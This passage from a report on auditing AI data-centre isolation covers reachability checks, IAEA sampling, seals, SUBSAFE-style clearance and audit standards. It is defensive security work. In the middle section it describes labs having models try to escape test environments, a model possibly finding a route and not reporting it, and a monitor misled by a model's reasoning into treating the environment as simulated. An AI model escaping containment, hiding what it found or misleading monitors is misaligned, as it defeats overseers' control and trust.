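The analysis and the connection attempts are most useful when their results differ. If a connection succeeds on a path that the model shows as closed, the model is missing a device, a relay or a rule. The auditor should correct the model and repeat the whole analysis, since the same omission may hide other paths. If a connection fails on a path that the model shows as open, some undocumented protection may be blocking it, and an administrator could remove that protection without knowing what it does.

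Neither method rules out a flaw in an approved device. A firewall with a software vulnerability may let through packets that its rules forbid, and the model contains only the rules. The operator can prepare for this by ensuring that no single failure opens a route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls meant to prevent the compromise of one workload or supporting service from giving access to the internet by itself.

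An auditor can check for this on the graph. For each forbidden connection, the program scores each allowed step 0 and each blocked step 1, then finds the path with the lowest total. In the five-node example, once the cache has lost its internet access, the lowest total from the workload server to the internet is 1, so a single mistaken firewall rule would open that path. If the traffic had to pass two firewalls managed by different teams, the total would be 2. The score counts failures but doesn't reflect how likely they are, and two firewalls of the same model may share a flaw.

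The auditor can then report what the evidence supports, for example that the settings exported on 15 May allow no direct or known relayed path from the workload servers to the internet, and that connection attempts from 300 of the 10,000 environments failed.

### Drift

Settings change after an audit. An administrator might relax a rule during an outage, or a new project might need a connection that an old project's rules block. Configuration drift is the gradual build-up of such changes until the network no longer matches what the operator approved. If staff and software make 20 changes a day in the example hall, and one in a thousand opens a forbidden route, about seven such routes would open each year, most of them months before the next yearly audit.

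One answer is to check each change before it takes effect. Kazemian, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis*, note that existing checkers could not do this quickly enough because they first had to collect settings from the whole network. In a software-defined network, a central program controls the switches, and every proposed change passes through it. A checker placed there can update its model with each change and warn about any that breaks a rule. It will miss changes made directly on a device, so the operator still needs regular exports of settings from the devices.

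The operator can also leave small test programs running in each part of the network. Every few minutes, each one tries to reach the auditor's outside server and reports the result internally. The operator should get an alarm if an attempt succeeds or if a program stops reporting, since a missing report could otherwise be mistaken for a closed route.

AI companies have begun to use their own models for such tests. OpenAI says it is investing in automated tests in which its models continuously probe the boundaries of workloads and networks. Before outside testers evaluate a model, Anthropic asks them to have that model examine the test environment. The model reads the configuration, looks for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely. The environment has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second environment.

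An AI agent can try many more combinations than a person with a checklist, including relays that nobody thought to add to the graph. If the agent finds no route, that is limited evidence that none exists, because the result depends on the model's ability and the time it had. A more capable model may find a route that an older one missed, so the operator should repeat the test for each new model.

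A model may also find a route and fail to report it, or misjudge what it has found. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have detected its three main incidents. The monitors would have missed one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The outside server's log doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so if the log records a connection from a machine that is supposed to be offline, the route is open.

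## How much to inspect, when, and how to keep a checked item checked

A script can check every firewall setting in the example hall each day, but people have to open servers by hand. Two people would need about 78 working days to open all 1,250, so most auditors will open only a sample. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with stores of uranium and plutonium containers, and the IAEA has a standard formula for how many to check.

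### How many servers to open

Suppose somebody has altered *d* of the hall's *N* servers, and an auditor picks *n* servers at random. Any one altered server stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the altered servers escape independently of one another, the auditor misses all of them with probability (1 − n/N)^d. The auditor sets this equal to *b*, the highest chance of failure that is acceptable, and solves for *n*:

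n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If five servers have been altered and the auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing all of them, the sample size is 1,250 times one minus the fifth root of 0.05. That is 1,250 × 0.4507, or about 563.4, which the IAEA would round up to 564. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, and the table adds 95 per cent.

| Altered servers | 20% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
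|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 625 | 1,125 | 1,188 |
| 5 | 55 | 162 | 462 | 564 |
| 25 | 12 | 35 | 110 | 142 |

If there are that many altered servers, the inspection has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, but a clean sample does not mean the hall is 95 per cent likely to be clean.

The formula slightly overstates how many servers to inspect. Each altered server left out of the sample takes up one of the uninspected places, so the next is slightly less likely to be missed. For 25 altered servers, the exact sample size is 140, while the formula gives 142. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method never saves more than three samples in the cases that matter to nuclear inspectors. They still recommend considering it where each sample is expensive.

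The hardest number to choose is *d*. Nuclear inspectors base it on the amount of material needed to make a bomb, which for plutonium is about 8 kilograms. A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) describes 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. A thief would have to empty at least 22 of them to get 8 kilograms, so inspectors need to check only 48 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft.

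An auditor looking for access paths has no such minimum, because one altered server may be enough to give somebody access. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered server, the auditor would have to open 95 per cent of the servers in the hall, and may as well open them all. Sampling is much better at finding a large theft. If somebody had swapped 500 of the hall's 10,000 accelerators for cheaper chips, testing 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the cheaper chips.

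A random sample of 564 would also contain, on average, only two or three of the five altered servers, so the rest would stay in place. One emptied container may be enough to show a nuclear inspector that something is wrong, but a data-centre operator has to find every altered server. The IAEA calculates an additional sample when the first one turns up a defect. A data-centre operator would do better to work out what the altered server has in common with others, such as a delivery date or a repair technician, and open every server that shares it.

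Small samples can be useful if the auditor repeats them. Checking a fresh sample of 55 servers each month would give the auditor about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of five altered servers within a year. This takes 660 checks, compared with roughly 500 for the same chance in a single round, but it can also find servers altered during the year.

### When a check can miss what it is looking for

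The table is correct only if opening an altered server always reveals the alteration. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of recognising it. If a check recognises an alteration 70 per cent of the time, each altered server escapes with probability 1 − 0.7n/N, and the formula becomes:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d)) / 0.7

With five altered servers, the sample grows from 564 to 805. With one, the formula gives 1,697, but the hall has only 1,250 servers, and an auditor who opens them all has a 70 per cent chance of finding the altered one. With two, the chance of finding at least one is 91 per cent. One round can reach 95 per cent only if at least three servers are altered, and with three it takes 1,128 checks.

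Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, similarly extend the nuclear formula to imperfect instruments. If checking every item with such an instrument would exceed the detection goal, inspectors can reach the goal by enlarging the sample. Otherwise they need a more accurate instrument, which they can use on fewer items. An auditor of a data hall might check the outsides of 564 servers, open 142 of those and X-ray a handful of boards.

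Repeating the same check helps only if the misses are due to chance. A tired technician who overlooks a small circuit board in one server may notice it the next time, so if one full round has a 70 per cent chance of finding a single altered server, two rounds have a 91 per cent chance. But a camera that can't see inside a chip's package will miss extra silicon there in every round. The 70 per cent figure should therefore come from a trial in which inspectors try to find harmless test parts planted in a few servers.

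### Choosing the sample

The formula requires only that the auditor choose servers at random, so it applies even though an attacker doesn't alter servers at random. If the attacker can't predict which 564 servers the auditor will open, every set of five servers is equally likely to escape inspection.

The calculation fails when the choice follows a pattern. Suppose the auditor saves time by checking 71 whole racks out of 157 (about 564 servers). If a technician altered five servers in the same rack, the auditor's chance of finding any of them is the chance of picking that rack, or about 45 per cent. Checking every fifth server is also risky, because anyone who learns the starting point knows which 1,000 servers will not be checked, although the IAEA considers this a legitimate way to sample. The auditor should draw serial numbers with a random number generator on their own computer, and decline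 any suggestion from the staff to start with a convenient row.

An example in the IAEA manual suggests that an attacker would gain little by spreading alterations over servers, switches and storage. In a fuel plant with seven groups of containers, inspectors calculate the sample for each group as if the whole theft came from that group. The manual tests three ways of dividing a theft of 1,500 kilograms of uranium among the groups. The thief often has a good chance of escaping detection in any one group, but the chance of escaping detection in all of them is between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent, just within the 5 per cent limit. The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the thief picks the best strategy and the inspector picks the best response, and gets almost the same sample sizes.

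This works if the items within each group are about equally valuable. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when containers hold different amounts. A thief who takes the fullest containers can take fewer of them, so the right sample size becomes uncertain. Items in a data hall differ far more in value, since one storage unit may hold a complete copy of the model weights.

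It therefore makes sense to open all 24 storage and administration servers and sample the rest. The IAEA decides where to concentrate its effort by listing the plausible sequences of steps by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to. An auditor could similarly list the routes by which weights could leave the hall and check the equipment along each one. Part of the sample should still be random, because an attacker who can guess the auditor's priorities would choose a server that looks unimportant.

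### Surprise, and keeping things where they are

Even a random sample is worth little if somebody can move things before the auditor reaches them. In one form of this, which the IAEA calls "borrowing", a state brings material from another site to fill a gap during an inspection, so the inspectors count the same material at both sites. They can prevent this by visiting both sites at the same time or within a short period. An operator with two halls could move servers between them in the same way, and an auditor reading serial numbers would detect it only by comparing the lists from both halls.

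Under the main type of safeguards agreement, the IAEA gives a state at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may carry out some routine inspections with no notice. In states that have accepted additional inspection rights, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, and occasionally less.

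Two hours' notice is enough for staff to remove the shortcuts they know about, since anybody can unplug a modem in a few seconds. They often do this just to make the room look tidy, but the auditor would then see the hall in an unusually good state. Notice makes no difference to a modem that everyone has forgotten. For an unannounced visit to work, the operator has to arrange badges, safety training and an escort beforehand, or the auditor may spend the first hour at reception.

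Operators of nuclear fuel fabrication plants regularly send their operating data to an electronic "mailbox", and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the declarations with the plant. The operator therefore has to commit to an account before knowing when anyone will check it. A data-centre operator could similarly lodge its asset register and port map with the auditor every evening. If the auditor found an unlisted switch the next morning, the operator could not add it to the register and claim that it had been listed all along.

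Once the auditor has announced which servers are in the sample, nobody should move, restart or repair them until the check is over. Nuclear inspectors use seals or cameras to "freeze" material they haven't yet measured. If a check of 142 servers takes nine days, the auditor could seal all 142 on the first morning, or draw a new batch each morning. Urgent repairs can still go ahead if the auditor watches.

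Surprise visits are poor at finding things that exist only briefly. If a technician connects an unauthorised link for five days and then removes it, twelve visits on random days of the year would have only about a 15 per cent chance of coinciding with it. To detect short-lived connections, the operator needs equipment that monitors continuously between visits.

### Seals

A seal lets an auditor rely on an earlier check without repeating it. The IAEA defines one as a device that joins the moving parts of a container, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. The seal should show afterwards if somebody has been inside, but it doesn't lock the container.

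Passive seals have no electronics and can be used only once. Each has a unique number and distinctive markings, which inspectors compare with their records. Active seals have a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, for example of optical fibre, and logs each opening and closing. The IAEA stresses that inspectors have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself. If a rack's side panel can be unscrewed, for example, someone could get inside without breaking the seal on the front door.

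Checking a seal might take a minute, so an auditor could check the seals on all 1,250 servers in about 21 hours, whereas opening them all would take 625 hours. The saving shrinks as technicians open servers for repairs. If they open 30 a month, the auditor has to inspect and reseal up to 360 servers a year.

Seals have done badly in published tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested a range of commercial and government seals and got past every one without leaving obvious signs. The quickest attempt took three seconds, the slowest two hours, and the average was four minutes. More expensive seals were not necessarily better. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) discusses seals as a way of detecting tampering with computers and draws on a study of 94 types. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia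 and Pacheco, 2002) extends the laboratory's work to 198 more. According to DC Velocity's *it's in the way that you use it*, the laboratory concluded that how people use a seal matters more than its type, and that electronic seals are often very easy to defeat.

All these results come from one team of specialists and are either undated or more than twenty years old, so they may not apply to the newest designs. They show what a skilled person can do with practice and time alone with a seal, but not how often anybody does it. An auditor should still treat an intact seal as weak evidence against tampering if a spy could have spent four minutes alone with it.

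Seals are more useful against carelessness. A technician who replaces a network card and doesn't log it has no reason to disguise a broken seal. Leftover hardware mostly comes from people like this, so a cheap seal can be worthwhile if someone checks it. The auditor should photograph each seal after attaching it, keep unused seals locked away, and have a second person compare each seal with its photograph at the next visit.

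A broken seal doesn't prove tampering, since a passing trolley can break one. The IAEA requires prompt notice of such accidents and checks for tampering by measuring the material again. In a data hall, the auditor would open the server and inspect the hardware inside.

### Cameras and exits

Cameras make it harder to tamper with a seal unseen. Where material is difficult to measure again, the IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together, such as a seal and a camera, so that it can still track the material if one fails. Its equipment also sends regular reports on its own condition. An auditor should ask for the same, because it is easy to overlook a camera that has stopped recording until someone needs the footage.

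A camera can show that a person opened rack 31 at 02:10, but probably not which network card went in, so it works best alongside the item log and the work orders. The auditor could pick 20 door openings from the footage and ask for the matching work order for each, then pick 20 work orders and look for the work in the footage.

Some nuclear sites have doorway detectors that pick up radiation from material passing through. AI accelerators give off no such signal, so a guard at the exit of a data hall would have to inspect bags and scan the serial number of every part that leaves. If all the exits have this control, the auditor can be more confident that a server counted in May is still inside in November. These checks do not stop data from leaving through cables and radios.

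Monitoring equipment can itself become an access path. A camera that sends pictures to an auditor's office adds an outside connection of the kind the audit is looking for. It needs an entry in the reference record, and it should send data out without accepting commands from outside. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties vet and constrain any monitoring devices that inspectors attach to AI chips.

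### Inspecting AI data centres under a treaty

Several researchers have proposed using inspections of this kind to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. The inspectors would mainly look for undeclared chips and undeclared uses of declared ones, rather than leftover equipment such as modems. But because the operator would have a strong reason to deceive them, the proposals are a useful test of the methods above.

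*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries report where their AI data centres are and how many chips each one holds. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If someone could remove a chip and do useful work with it between visits, the hall would have continuous monitoring through cameras and perimeter controls. Moving chips into a few buildings would make all this easier, and companies could still own the chips.

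Their estimates of what is feasible vary widely.

| Measure | Scher and Thiergart's assessment in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High feasibility, less than a year |
| Visits, random samples and cameras | Technically possible now, politically difficult |
| Chips that securely report their own location | At least two years |
| A secure processor added beside each chip | One to two years to develop, and another to produce and fit |
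| Searching for secret data centres | Useful, but not reliable enough to depend on |

The register may be harder than its rating suggests, because millions of AI chips already existed and, as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody was tracking them centrally. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. This is also why Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for hidden buildings. They think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but the example hall has only 10,000, and they warn that several sites of even 5,000 chips might be able to train a model together.

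Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are somewhat more hopeful about finding undeclared sites. They suggest looking for heat in satellite images, unexplained electricity use, sudden increases in chip imports and unusual payments. None of these is dependable alone. Electricity readings, for instance, may reveal only large violations. They propose combining the methods because one may catch what another misses.

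A declared site may also contain an undeclared room. Satellite images won't help much in finding one, but an auditor can measure the building, compare the floor area with the drawings and follow any power cable or cooling pipe that is larger than the listed equipment needs. The audit agreement should give the auditor the right to open any door on the site at short notice.

Staff may know about a room or a line that no instrument would find. Baker and colleagues include protected whistleblowing and private interviews among their six ways to verify an agreement. Both could begin with relatively little preparation, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that methods based on chips and sensors could still be evaded until much more research is done. Whistleblowing works less well if only a few loyal people know the secret, and interviews work less well if those people can lie without being caught.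 An auditor of a single hall can also interview a night-shift technician without a manager in the room.

### Labour and secrecy

Opening only some of the servers would help answer the objection that these inspections take too many people. Opening all 1,250 in the example hall would take about 156 person-days, which is about three times the most the IAEA may spend in a year (50) on routine inspections of a reactor under its main type of agreement. Opening 142 would take about 18.

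Baker roughly estimated that inspecting the chips in AI data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. His estimate covers only data centres that do very large AI computations, and it assumes the chips have built-in verification features, which still need development. He also notes that states may be willing to spend less on AI inspections because they have treated AI security as a lower priority.

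Secrecy is probably the harder objection. Wasil and colleagues expect countries to see on-site inspections as intrusive, and AI companies have reason to keep strangers away from their model weights. Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But model weights, unlike missiles, are easy to copy. Baker's optimism therefore depends on methods that let inspectors check chips without seeing the data on them.

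Nuclear inspectors have a partial solution called managed access. A state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. In a data hall, the operator could switch off screens and cover a confidential cooling design while the auditor reads serial numbers and traces cables. If the operator keeps a room closed and offers no other way to check it, the auditor should list that room as uninspected.

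The operator can also reduce the risk that auditors pose by providing their cameras and laptops and keeping the storage drives afterwards. The auditors then need a way to check that this equipment works as claimed, for example by choosing it at random from several sealed boxes. Each item should be logged at the door like a contractor's tools, whoever supplies it.

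## Clearing a system for operation: submarines and chemical plants

Without a clearance rule, an operator can start a training run even after an auditor has reported serious faults in the data hall. Under such a rule, the system stays off until somebody has recorded evidence that its critical boundary matches the design. The critical boundary consists of the parts whose failure would let something enter or escape that shouldn't. Any later work on the boundary cancels the clearance for the part that was worked on. The US Navy has cleared submarines this way since 1963, and US law requires chemical plants to follow a looser version.

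### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, contains the Navy's account of what probably happened.

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew couldn't reach the equipment they needed to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical parts, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Compressed air should then have forced the water out of the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them.

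During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of the 3,000 joints with ultrasound, then a new technique. They worked on a "not-to-delay" basis, which meant the testing was not allowed to delay the submarine. About 14 per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in total. If the 145 were a random sample, the true number was probably between about 250 and 600. The sample was large enough to reveal a serious problem, but the submarine went to sea with about 2,850 joints not tested with ultrasound.

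### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to let it recover from flooding, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Its requirements apply to the structures, systems and components critical to this purpose, which the Navy shows on diagrams in "boundary books" for each submarine. Sullivan says the Navy redrew the boundary after improving submarines' ability to recover and its own control of materials.

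Certification covers design, material, fabrication and testing, and it depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. This means a recorded fact that somebody else can check, such as a test form with the measured values and the signature of the worker who did the job. If the record is missing, the Navy won't certify the work, even if the result is good and an experienced welder vouches for it. Independent reviewers check the records, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine.

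The difference between evidence and assurance also matters in a data hall. A contractor's statement that the modem has gone is an assurance, while evidence would be a dated photograph of the empty bracket together with a door log entry showing that a modem with the right serial number left the building. In the incidents at Anthropic, the statement that the test machines had no internet access was an assurance, and a recorded attempt to connect from one of them would have been evidence.

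The Navy divides the decision among separate offices. A programme manager is responsible for the submarine's cost, schedule and compliance. A technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to accept any departure from them. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with representatives of the other two offices present, and any participant can stop the process until a problem is resolved. This approval covers only sea trials, and the submarine needs a second review afterwards before it may operate without restrictions.

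After certification, any work inside the boundary falls under re-entry control, which is meant to return every part to its fully certified condition. The paperwork identifies the job and the standards the result must meet. The people who authorise, perform and certify the work and its tests all sign by name, and their records become part of the submarine's certification evidence. The Navy also schedules inspections of critical parts that nobody has worked on, because use, age and the sea can wear them down.

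There are two main types of audit. A certification audit examines a single submarine after construction or major maintenance, using a planned sample of the work records and installed equipment. A functional audit examines an organisation, such as a shipyard or an engineering office, to see whether its procedures can produce work that deserves certification. Auditors also watch work in progress and audit the Navy's own headquarters. In a data centre, a certification audit would check whether a particular group of racks is fit to start, and a functional audit might check whether the cabling contractor's records are reliable.

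### The Navy's record since 1963

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by October 2003, when Sullivan testified. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and the evidence suggests that the programme would not have prevented the loss. No certified submarine had sunk when he testified.

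This is a strong record, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. The Navy also replaced its older submarines with new designs during those decades, and Sullivan was describing a programme he was partly responsible for.

His testimony is probably more useful to an auditor where it describes problems. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE, and in 1985 it set up an independent safety and quality office. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the boundary, and several certified components had failures or other incidents. A senior review group found that past success had encouraged complacency. About twenty years after Thresher sank, people had begun to treat standards as goals. A data centre auditor can look for the same decline by counting the requirements the operator waived each year and how many of those waivers are still open.

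### Changes and start-ups in chemical plants

Chemical plants have to review changes and check equipment before they start it, though they have no single certificate like a submarine's. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* is the text of a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule, usually known as 1910.119, that applies to plants handling large enough quantities of dangerous chemicals.

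The rule's section on management of change requires a plant to have a written procedure for changes to its chemicals, technology, equipment and operating methods. Before any change, the plant must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also update its drawings and instructions, and train the affected workers before restarting.

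The procedure exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A less detailed specification therefore exempts more replacements. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* mentions replacing a steel valve with a brass one as a subtle change that needs evaluation. It also counts revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms as equipment changes. In the example hall, a new network card with old firmware would be a replacement in kind if the specification gave only the card's model, but not if it gave the exact firmware version.

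A pre-startup safety review takes place before dangerous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified plant. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design specifications, that adequate procedures are in place and that the operators have finished their training. They also confirm that a new plant's hazards have been analysed and the resulting recommendations dealt with, or that the change to a modified plant has gone through the change procedure.

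The rule has a gap, because a modification triggers the review only if it is significant enough to alter the plant's written safety information, which includes the piping and instrument diagrams. The plant can therefore restart without a review if nobody realises that a small change affects the diagrams. For an isolated group of servers, a safer trigger would be any work on the boundary, whether or not anyone thinks it affects a drawing.

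A team can confirm that the equipment matches the design by walking down the piping line by line. A branch missing from the drawing is the chemical plant's equivalent of an undocumented cable. OSHA's instructions for a refinery inspection programme that began in 2007 suggested a similar check, in which inspectors could compare five randomly selected piping circuits with their "as-built" drawings and with their isometric drawings, which show the pipe's route in three dimensions.

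The programme's instructions also required inspectors to concentrate on whether employers followed their own safety documents, because OSHA had typically found that refineries and large chemical plants had extensive documents but had not put them into practice adequately. For example, inspectors picked one past pre-startup review at random and asked for the training records, change reviews and updated information behind it. In 2017, the agency merged the refinery programme into a wider one for chemical plants, according to OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2009), a later version of the instructions.

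### A disused pipe in Texas

On 16 February 2007, a propane fire at the Valero McKee refinery near Sunray, Texas, injured three employees and a contractor and shut the refinery for two months. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the damaged unit resumed operation almost a year after the fire, and direct losses reportedly exceeded $50 million.

The propane escaped from the piping of a disused control station that workers had left connected to the live process. This made the piping a "dead-leg", a section of pipe with no flow through it. CSB (2008) concluded that water had probably leaked through a valve into the piping, frozen there and cracked it. High-pressure propane then escaped through the crack and ignited. The CSB report, *LPG Fire at Valero*, lists protecting dead-legs from freezing first among its key issues.

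The pipe had probably been out of use since the early 1990s, when another company, Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, owned the refinery. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reveals likely cause of Valero refinery fire* reports that this company had not identified the hazards of the dead-leg, and had not removed the piping, protected it from freezing, or closed it off with blinds, the solid plates that seal a pipe.

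OSHA's rule dates from about the time the pipe went out of use, so it may not have required a review of that change. But the rule also requires a hazard analysis of each covered process. The last of the initial analyses were due by May 1997, with updates at least every five years. The unit used high-pressure propane, so the rule presumably covered it, and a team should have had at least two chances to notice the pipe before 2007.

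A data hall can acquire dead-legs too. Suppose the operator replaces an old temperature-monitoring system and switches off its server, but leaves the cable from its sensors plugged into a live switch. The new system works, so nobody has a reason to think about the old cable, and a boundary list based on the equipment in use would leave it out. The list therefore has to include anything still attached, and "out of service" should mean that somebody has removed the connection or physically blocked it.

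### Clearing a test area in the example hall

Suppose the operator of the example hall sets aside eight racks for testing how good new AI models are at hacking. The area has 64 servers, its own switches, a storage unit and an administrator's console. It is meant to have no network connection to the rest of the hall or to the outside, and staff bring in data on drives through a transfer desk. Like the hall, the clearance procedure that follows is hypothetical. It adapts the Navy's and the chemical industry's rules and is not an established standard.

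The operator begins with the boundary list, which covers everything that could carry data across the edge of the area. The list includes the cooling controller but not the coolant pipes, which cross the edge without carrying data.

| On the boundary list | Evidence before the area may start | What cancels the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 servers | Serial numbers, photographs of the open cases, signed firmware statements | Someone opens, moves or replaces a server |
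| Management controllers | Exported accounts, firmware versions, a failed login with the factory password | A change of firmware, account or main board |
| Cables and switch ports | A port map with the names of the two people who traced every cable | Someone plugs in or unplugs a cable |
| Switch settings | The running settings, a reachability analysis, a log of connection attempts | Any change to the settings |
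| Cooling and power controls | Photographs of the open cabinets, a list of radios, a radio survey | A supplier opens a cabinet or connects remotely |
| Transfer desk | A list of approved drives, a test showing that it rejects others | A new drive, or a change to the desk's software |

The 64 servers have 704 network ports. At the rates assumed for the whole hall, two people would need about 59 hours to trace the cables and another 32 to open the servers, or roughly 11 working days. All 1,250 servers would take about 221 working days. The boundary should therefore be as small as the purpose allows, and it helps to decide before anyone installs the racks which work needs isolation.

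Three people have to sign. The manager of the test area assembles the evidence, because wanting the area to run gives the manager a reason to finish the paperwork. A network engineer who doesn't report to that manager confirms that the evidence meets the requirements, and is the only person who may accept an exception. Someone from the security team checks a sample of the records against the racks. None of them may sign for work they did themselves, and any of them can keep the area switched off. The site director then approves a trial run with a harmless program in place of a real model. If the trial produces no unexpected traffic, the director approves normal use after a second review.

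Suppose a network card fails in server 17. A technician opens a re-entry form that names the server, the job and the approved card and firmware. Server 17 loses its clearance as soon as the technician unplugs it, but the other 63 servers keep theirs. After the repair, a second person photographs the open case, records the new card's serial number and firmware version, and checks the server's 11 cables against the port map. The server then runs the connection tests on a separate switch. It rejoins the others only when the technician, the second person and the network engineer have signed the form.

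Work on one part of the system can cancel the clearance of a much larger area. If an administrator changes one rule on the switch that connects all 64 servers, the change may open a route for every one of them, so the whole area needs new connection tests. The operator should decide in advance which parts lose their clearance after each kind of work. Otherwise, a tired technician may have to decide in the middle of the night, when it is easiest to say that only one server is affected.

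A switch can log when each connection goes down and comes back. To audit this procedure, the auditor picks ten interruptions from the past month's log and asks for the matching re-entry forms. As with the asset register, only checking the forms against the log would miss any interruption for which nobody filled in a form.

### Adversaries and daily changes

The Navy's record of submarine losses is weak evidence of how well a clearance procedure would resist a spy. Water presses on every joint, whether or not anyone has inspected it, but a spy can look for gaps and forge records. Someone who wants to get into the test area can study the boundary list and use something that isn't on it, wait until everyone has signed, or be one of the people who sign.

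Testing a data centre is also harder. A pipe that holds at a given pressure during a test will probably hold at the same pressure soon afterwards, but even if 300 connection attempts fail, an attacker can still try something the test didn't cover. An AI model under test might do the same without outside help.

Objective quality evidence was designed to expose careless work, so a signature is often enough. Against a dishonest insider, the operator also needs records that the insider can't alter alone, such as a photograph sent straight to the auditor or a switch log that technicians can't edit. Making part of the check unpredictable also helps. In the refinery programme, OSHA inspectors used some questions that changed every few weeks and were kept off the agency's public website. The clearance should also expire after a fixed time, say 90 days, even if no work has been recorded, because an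 attacker won't record their work on a re-entry form.

The pace of change is a separate problem. In the earlier examples, staff and software change about 20 settings a day across the hall, and technicians open about 30 servers a month. The test area has 5 per cent of the servers, so it would have about one settings change a day and one or two servers opened for repair a month. Staff could manage the repairs by hand, but if each settings change stopped the area for a day of checks and signatures, the area would hardly ever run.

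The operator can therefore treat hardware and settings differently. Work on hardware needs people and signatures, but for settings, a script can repeat the reachability analysis and the connection tests within minutes, and restore the clearance only if every result is as expected. The script should run on a machine that the models under test can't reach. The operator can also freeze all settings during a test, as long as it allows emergency changes and stops the test when somebody makes one. These measures deal with settings drift only inside the boundary, so the rest of the hall needs separate checks.

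The procedure needs little adaptation to catch ordinary mistakes. A forgotten modem, like a disused pipe, stays in place during an inspection, and a complete boundary list with a record for each item gives staff a good chance of finding it before start-up. Clearance protects less well against an adversary, but someone who opens a server without a form risks leaving a broken seal or an interruption in the switch log that doesn't match any job.

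Data centres also face much the same pressure to start on time as shipyards, so the independent signatures are worth keeping whether the threat is an accident or a spy. If the record for one cable is missing on a Friday evening, the network engineer can refuse to sign, and the weekend's test must wait until someone traces the cable.

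## Who audits AI data centres, under which standards and laws

The network engineer who can delay a weekend's test works for the operator. Insurers, governments and customers who rent accelerators usually can't send their own engineers into the data hall, so they rely on reports from outside auditors. Most of these reports follow SOC 2 or ISO 27001, general security standards that predate today's AI clusters. Standards for AI data centres go much further but are still drafts. Few laws require anyone from outside to enter the building.

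### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

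ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body examines the organisation's policies, risk assessment and controls, does a smaller audit each year, and repeats the full audit every three years. The 2022 version lists 93 controls, including an asset inventory, cable protection and configuration management. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

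Under both standards, the company being audited decides what the audit covers. The operator of the example hall could hold a genuine ISO 27001 certificate that covers only its head office and customer website. Anyone relying on such a certificate should therefore first check whether its scope includes the management network, the cooling controls and any test environments that other companies run.

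Auditors then test a sample. For example, a SOC 2 auditor might check whether a manager approves every maintenance job by looking for a signature on 25 of the year's work orders. If 5 per cent of the year's orders are unsigned, there is about a 28 per cent chance (0.95²⁵) that the sample includes none of them. A larger sample would lower that chance, but any check that starts from the records would still miss a job that has no work order. Many auditors also visit the building and look at doors, guards and cameras, but neither standard requires them to trace cables or look for modems.

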